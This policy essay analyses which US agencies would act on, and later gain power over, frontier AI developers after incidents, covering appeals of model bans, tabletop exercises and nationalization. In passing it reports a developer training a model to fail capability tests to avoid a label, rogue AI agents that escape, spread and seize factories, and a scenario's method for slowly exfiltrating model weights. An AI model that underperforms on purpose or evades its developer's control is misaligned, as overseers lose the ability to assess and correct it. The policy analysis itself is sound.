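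The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission acts. If an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to withdraw a model, at least one member of the other party would have to agree. That would make it harder for the president to punish a company he disliked. But a president who opposed regulation could dismiss both members of the other party, and the commission would then be unable to withdraw any model.

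### Should the NSA mark its own test?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to letting the NSA both set the threshold for a covered frontier model and apply it, because nobody outside the process has the expertise to catch the agency's mistakes. If the NSA chose a badly designed test, for example, its own results would probably seem to confirm the design.

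As a remedy, the article proposes outside assessors from federally funded research and development centers, private organizations that do research for government sponsors. The Defense Department would choose them from candidates such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The article also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

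This would make the assessors independent of the companies, but not really of the government. The NSA sponsors one of the centers that the Federation of American Scientists names, which the Institute for Defense Analyses runs, so a researcher there who criticized the threshold would be criticizing the center's sponsor. The assessors could be more independent if they also sent their findings directly to the intelligence committees and Commerce's testing center.

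There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret, but they don't prevent an outsider with a security clearance from checking the work. The tasks may include unfixed flaws in real software, so publishing them would help attackers. A developer that knew the tasks could also train its model to fail them and avoid the label.

For example, suppose the test has 100 tasks, the threshold is 60, and a model completes 62. If the tasks are a fair sample of the skill, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The model's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 52 to 72 percent. An outside assessor could report that the result was too close to the threshold to be conclusive without revealing any of the tasks.

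### Appealing a mistaken order

Suppose a government tester reports that a new model has written working code for attacking a power grid, and an agency acts on the report. The developer then runs the code and finds that it does nothing. The developer's chances of getting the mistake corrected depend on which agency acted and under which law.

| Source of the order | Is the model unavailable during the appeal? | How soon could someone rule on it? | Can the developer win by showing that the code doesn't work? | What can it see? |
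|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, by letter | Yes, in practice | A judge could pause the order within days | Probably not on that ground alone | What Commerce chooses to share |
| Defense Department, as a supply chain risk | Only for military work | Nearly seven months in Anthropic's case | Possibly | The unclassified record |
| Homeland Security, under the AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | About a week, from the department itself | Possibly | Unclear |
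| Commerce, under the FRONTIER Act | Yes, if the order is a full suspension | Up to 40 days, from the department itself | Yes | Probably the unclassified evidence |
| A judge, under Anthropic's draft bill | Not until the judge agrees | Before the order takes effect | Yes | Probably the unclassified evidence |

If BIS sends a letter, the developer can ask the Commerce Department to reconsider. Export rules allow appeals of many BIS decisions to the under secretary who runs the bureau. But Lutnick, the under secretary's boss, signed the June letter himself. The developer could also apply for a license, which can take 90 days. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, criticizes the government for presenting its evidence against Fable 5 verbally, which makes an error much harder to find.

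The developer's quickest option is to ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order. It would have to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The broken code would serve mainly as evidence that the department had some other motive. If Commerce lifted the ban first, the judge might dismiss the case because there was nothing left to decide. Courts sometimes continue a case when the government is likely to reissue a short-lived order. The developer could point out that Commerce has done this before and kept the right to do it again, but Legion dropped its lawsuit, so nobody tested that argument.

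The Defense Department could only ban the model from military work. Under the statute that the D.C. Circuit considered, the department normally gives a company 30 days to respond before a ban, but can skip this step in an urgent case. The company then has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit for review. The court can consider whether the decision was arbitrary, so the broken code would be directly relevant.

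Anthropic got a faster result from an ordinary federal court in California, which blocked the government's actions 23 days after Hegseth signed the designations. Even that was longer than the June export ban lasted. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) also named the Treasury, State and Commerce departments, so one judge could deal with several agencies at once.

New laws could speed up appeals. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Department of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and the department would have five days to answer, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9917*. The company could then go to court. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) adds that the department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order.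 They might notice a mistake, but they could not veto the order.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could present the broken code at its hearing with Commerce. If it lost in the federal district court, it could appeal to the D.C. Circuit, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Congress would also get a report every six months on the use of the power.

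Anthropic's draft gives the developer the most protection because Commerce would have to convince a judge first. The developer could bring an engineer to court to show that the code did nothing. It is unclear how quickly the judge would have to decide or how the draft would treat classified evidence.

The First Amendment might eventually require prompt court review when an agency refuses to license a model. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a state film censor had to carry the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a judge. Courts haven't settled whether releasing a model is speech, but if they decide it is, a licensing law without those protections could be struck down.

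Winning in court may not repair the damage. Legion told the court that it could never regain the ground it lost while Fable 5 was unavailable, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). A developer that earned $5 million a day from a model would lose $90 million if the model were unavailable for 18 days, and would struggle to recover that from the government even if it won its case.

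### Are the fastest agencies the hardest to check?

BIS is the clearest example of an agency that can act quickly and is hard to overrule, because its letters take effect at once and the law limits court review of them. The Defense Department also acted quickly against Anthropic, but a judge blocked it less than a month later. The NSA is hard to check, but its secrecy doesn't help it act quickly because it can't order a company to do anything.

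How fast an agency can act depends mostly on which steps it can skip beforehand. It can still be held accountable afterward, as the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is after taking emergency powers. Congress could likewise let BIS keep sending letters to AI companies without notice, but allow a judge to review the facts as soon as a letter arrives.

Rasser suggests a 72-hour review of an urgent claim, followed by a temporary order that lapses unless the agency produces a written finding within 30 days. Maldonado would also require the government to show, before restricting an American model, that open or foreign models couldn't already do the same thing. The June order might have failed that test. The test would protect companies from pointless bans, but the government might have to act before it had checked every rival model. A temporary order could allow that, provided the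 government had to finish the comparison before renewing it.

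## How would the kind of incident change which agency takes charge?

The kind of incident would probably determine which agency acts in the first days, but it would have less effect on which agency has power over AI companies a year later. An outbreak would bring in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and a stolen model would bring in the FBI's counterintelligence agents. Neither regulates AI developers, so lasting authority could easily go to an agency that played a small part in the emergency. The Commerce Department is the most likely to gain that authority, except after a theft, when the Defense Department has a better chance.

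The percentages in both tables are rough judgments based on the agencies' current powers and the bills before Congress. None comes from an expert survey or a forecasting market.

| Incident | Likely to lead in the first days | Legal power it would use | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by AI agents | CISA, with the FBI investigating (65%) | CISA's orders to civilian agencies and the FBI's search warrants | Evidence that a foreign military directed the agents |
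| Biological attack aided by AI | HHS, with the FBI investigating (90%) | A public health emergency declaration and the law against biological weapons | An attack on American troops overseas |
| Theft of a leading model by a foreign state | FBI (75%) | The law against economic espionage | A theft from a military network |
| A developer's loss of control over its own system | Commerce, through CAISSI (45%) | None over the developer, only a voluntary agreement | The system spreading to other networks, or the White House stepping in |

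The second table shows estimates of which agency would have gained the most power over AI developers a year after the incident, counting binding contract terms as well as new laws. The estimates are for an incident much worse than July's attack on Hugging Face, and differences of five or ten points between them mean little.

| Incident | Commerce | Defense, including the NSA | Homeland Security | Another body | No agency |
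|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 35% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Biological attack | 35% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| Theft | 20% | 45% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Loss of control | 45% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 25% |

Commerce leads in three of the rows mostly because the most complete bill already names it and because it has testers and a way to pressure companies.

### A cyberattack by AI agents

A 2016 presidential directive gave the FBI the job of investigating major cyberattacks and the Department of Homeland Security the job of helping the victims. The FBI and CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, would probably start with the same roles, although neither could simply order a developer to shut down its model.

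RAND, a nonprofit research organization, has tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise with 50 participants in total. Each group played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

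The players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they saw the incident as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible, so a wrong early guess could be very harmful. It could also put the wrong agency in charge, since the Defense Department would lead the response to an act of war but has no obvious claim to lead the response to a software company's accident. The FBI and the NSA would therefore have a lot of influence over who leads, because they would do much of the work to identify the attacker.

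All four groups of players wanted to shut down infected systems but thought the government was bad at it. They also wanted people who could analyze an AI model quickly, either inside the government or through a partnership with AI companies. CAISI or the NSA could do some of that analysis, but in RAND's account the players did not settle on a lead agency.

The exercise is limited evidence about what a real cabinet would do. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the same run. RAND says it invited participants from the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, but does not list the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. The discussions may therefore have given CISA too little weight.

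European officials have practiced responding to a related problem, in which criminals used a fictional, government-backed model for cyberattacks. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. A government that backs a model can pressure its developer as a sponsor, whereas the US government would mostly be dealing with companies funded by other investors.

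Commerce would be the agency most likely to be in charge a year after an attack like the one in RAND's exercise, though the FRONTIER Act might not have helped Commerce during the attack. The exercise's 26 deaths are below the bill's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so Commerce would have had to show that worse harm was imminent. If a foreign state had directed the agents, Congress would be more likely to give money and powers to the NSA and the rest of the Defense Department.

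### A biological attack aided by AI

HHS would treat an AI-designed virus much like any other dangerous outbreak. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which is part of HHS, would identify the virus and trace its spread. The Secretary could declare a public health emergency, which lasts up to 90 days unless renewed. The *Pandemic Playbook*, guidance for coordinating the response through the National Security Council, was meant to be used alongside a federal plan for biological incidents and HHS's own plan for pandemic flu. HHS therefore has more existing plans to draw on than an agency facing a runaway AI agent.

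The FBI would look for whoever made the virus. Making a biological agent for use as a weapon is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison. If investigators found a chatbot account on a suspect's laptop, they could get a warrant for the conversations. The warrant might be the government's first contact with the AI company, perhaps weeks after the first patients fell ill.

Neither HHS nor the FBI could easily make the company withdraw the model. Commerce could try another export letter, with a better legal basis than in June, because section 744.4 of the export rules covers biological and chemical weapons anywhere in the world. A court would still have to accept that answering a prompt is an export.

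RAND's exercise on a biological incident shows why AI companies might not get a new regulator even after a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of the exercise with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus accidentally escaped and caused a pandemic, while governments and other groups raced to get similar weapons.

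The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would mean more money for HHS. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people and states who might misuse them. If Congress concentrated on misuse, HHS and the FBI would grow, but developers could continue mostly as they had before. HHS might also get power over companies that sell synthetic DNA, because someone with a design for a virus still has to build the virus.

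If Congress did want to restrict models, Commerce would have the advantage because CAISI already tests for biological risks. The Energy Department is a serious rival because of its laboratories. Energy and HHS account for most of the 30 percent under "another body".

### A foreign state steals a leading model

If another government stole a model's weights, the FBI would investigate under the Economic Espionage Act, which allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The NSA could help find out how the thieves got in. But investigators can't undo the theft once the weights have been copied, so the lasting changes would mostly be about protecting the next model.

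*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, has the most detailed account of how such a theft might work. China uses an insider's access to take a model of about three terabytes from OpenBrain, an invented American company. About 25 servers each leak roughly 4 percent of it, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in network traffic. Each piece leaves the data center in a couple of minutes, and the whole operation takes less than two hours. If the estimate is roughly right, an agency that waited for a report would be too late to stop the theft.

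In the story, OpenBrain shows the model to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and CAISI before the theft, and the president responds by adding security requirements to the company's defense contract. After the theft, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. A few months later, the contract requires clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. The writers assumed these steps, and no officials played them out in an exercise.

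The assumptions are plausible because Trump's June memorandum already tells defense and intelligence officials to help companies protect their technology. In panels on AI and cyber risk summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants worried that many AI companies still had security closer to that of a university or a startup. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, CAISSI and federally funded research centers write security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility.

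The Defense Department could write such guidelines into its contracts without waiting for Congress, though a company can refuse the department's terms, as Anthropic did in February. Commerce could bring back the export control on model weights that it dropped in November, but spies would ignore the license requirement. Commerce could do more to punish the companies that received the stolen model, by cutting off their supply of American chips.

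The answer changes if the foreign state copies the model through distillation instead of stealing the weights. The Institute for Progress recommends action against distillation by the FTC, the Justice Department, BIS, CAISSI and Congress, but not the Defense Department. Soldiers guarding a data center wouldn't prevent distillation, which someone can do by asking a chatbot millions of questions.

### A developer loses control of its own system

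If an AI system ignored its developer's commands but stayed inside the company's data center, the government might learn about it only if the company chose to report it. Under the voluntary practices published in October, companies would send such reports to CAISSI and the NSA. CAISSI has the better working relationship with developers, but the Super Intelligence Force is building its own reporting channel, so Commerce has only an estimated 45 percent chance of leading in the first days.

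*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) warned about this kind of confusion. In its hypothetical scenario, a company's newest system speeds up AI research tenfold. Some employees fear that the system threatens national security, but they don't know whom in the government to tell. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by specialists, inspectors inside the companies and a clear division of responsibilities among agencies. It suggests that either CAISSI or CISA could interview employees regularly. More than two years later, the jobs of hearing from developers and from victims are still split among several offices.

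An exercise held alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington in April 2025 also showed that officials' plans were lacking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how participants played bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. The October practices now give companies a partial manual, but they don't specify which agency would lead the government's response.

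A small incident may not give any agency new authority. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts loss-of-control events into three degrees. The mildest, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm but fall below the economic threshold that the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies use for national-level events. The Hugging Face attack was probably a deviation, and five months later no agency had new legal power over developers.

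After a worse incident, Commerce would have a good chance of getting lasting authority, because the FRONTIER Act would let it stop a company from using a model internally. If the system were running on a military network, the Defense Department could shut it down there without a new law and would probably run its own investigation of the failure. If a system escaped and damaged other organizations, CISA and the FBI would treat the incident as a cyberattack, at least at first.

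### Would the government take over the companies?

Some writers have predicted that the government would run frontier AI itself. The best-known prediction is in a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *Situational Awareness* forecast a government project to build superintelligence, comparable to the Manhattan Project. As of early December 2026 the leading developers are still private companies, but that doesn't yet disprove the forecast, because he expected some version of the project by 2027 or 2028.

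*Soft Nationalization*, a reply published the same year by the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that control would grow gradually. It lists 13 sets of measures, ranging from ordinary oversight to government ownership, and treats a full takeover as a last resort. It notes that Aschenbrenner also allowed for defense contracts and voluntary agreements, though most of his argument was about a centralized project. The events of 2026 fit the gradual account better, since the government used an export letter, a contract dispute and a voluntary accord. One reader objected that the legal and economic obstacles to a takeover would matter much less if officials became frightened of superintelligence. This is a good objection because a major incident might frighten them.

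The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from after the June dispute over Fable 5, also expects gradual control. Its stages run from access to information, through conditions on releases, to close integration with the military. The essay argues that the dispute left it unclear who has the authority to delay or restrict a model, and that this uncertainty is unlikely to survive further incidents. It lists four possible triggers for more control:

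- a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold of dangerous ability
- a training run or release that the government learns about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

The last two kinds of incident would help the Defense Department most. The second would help whichever agency could demand information from developers, a power neither CAISI nor the NSA has today.

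A third RAND exercise involved a shock without any attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. Players first heard that China would spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have built it and asked for government support. Players who thought the first to build it would gain a large advantage wanted an aggressive response that skipped normal government procedures. Such a response would favor the White House over an agency that has to write rules and take public comments. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

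*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that the US government has already centralized AI development, possibly using the Defense Production Act. In AI 2027, officials plan to use that law to give other companies' data centers to OpenBrain. In one of the story's two endings, the government combines the leading projects and brings in outside researchers.

The government seems unlikely to take over even one leading developer within a year of a serious incident, perhaps a 5 percent chance, because the administration opposes regulation and a takeover would lead to a legal fight. A theft by China would raise that chance somewhat. If the president used the Defense Production Act to take control of data centers, the Commerce Department would hold that power unless he reassigned it.
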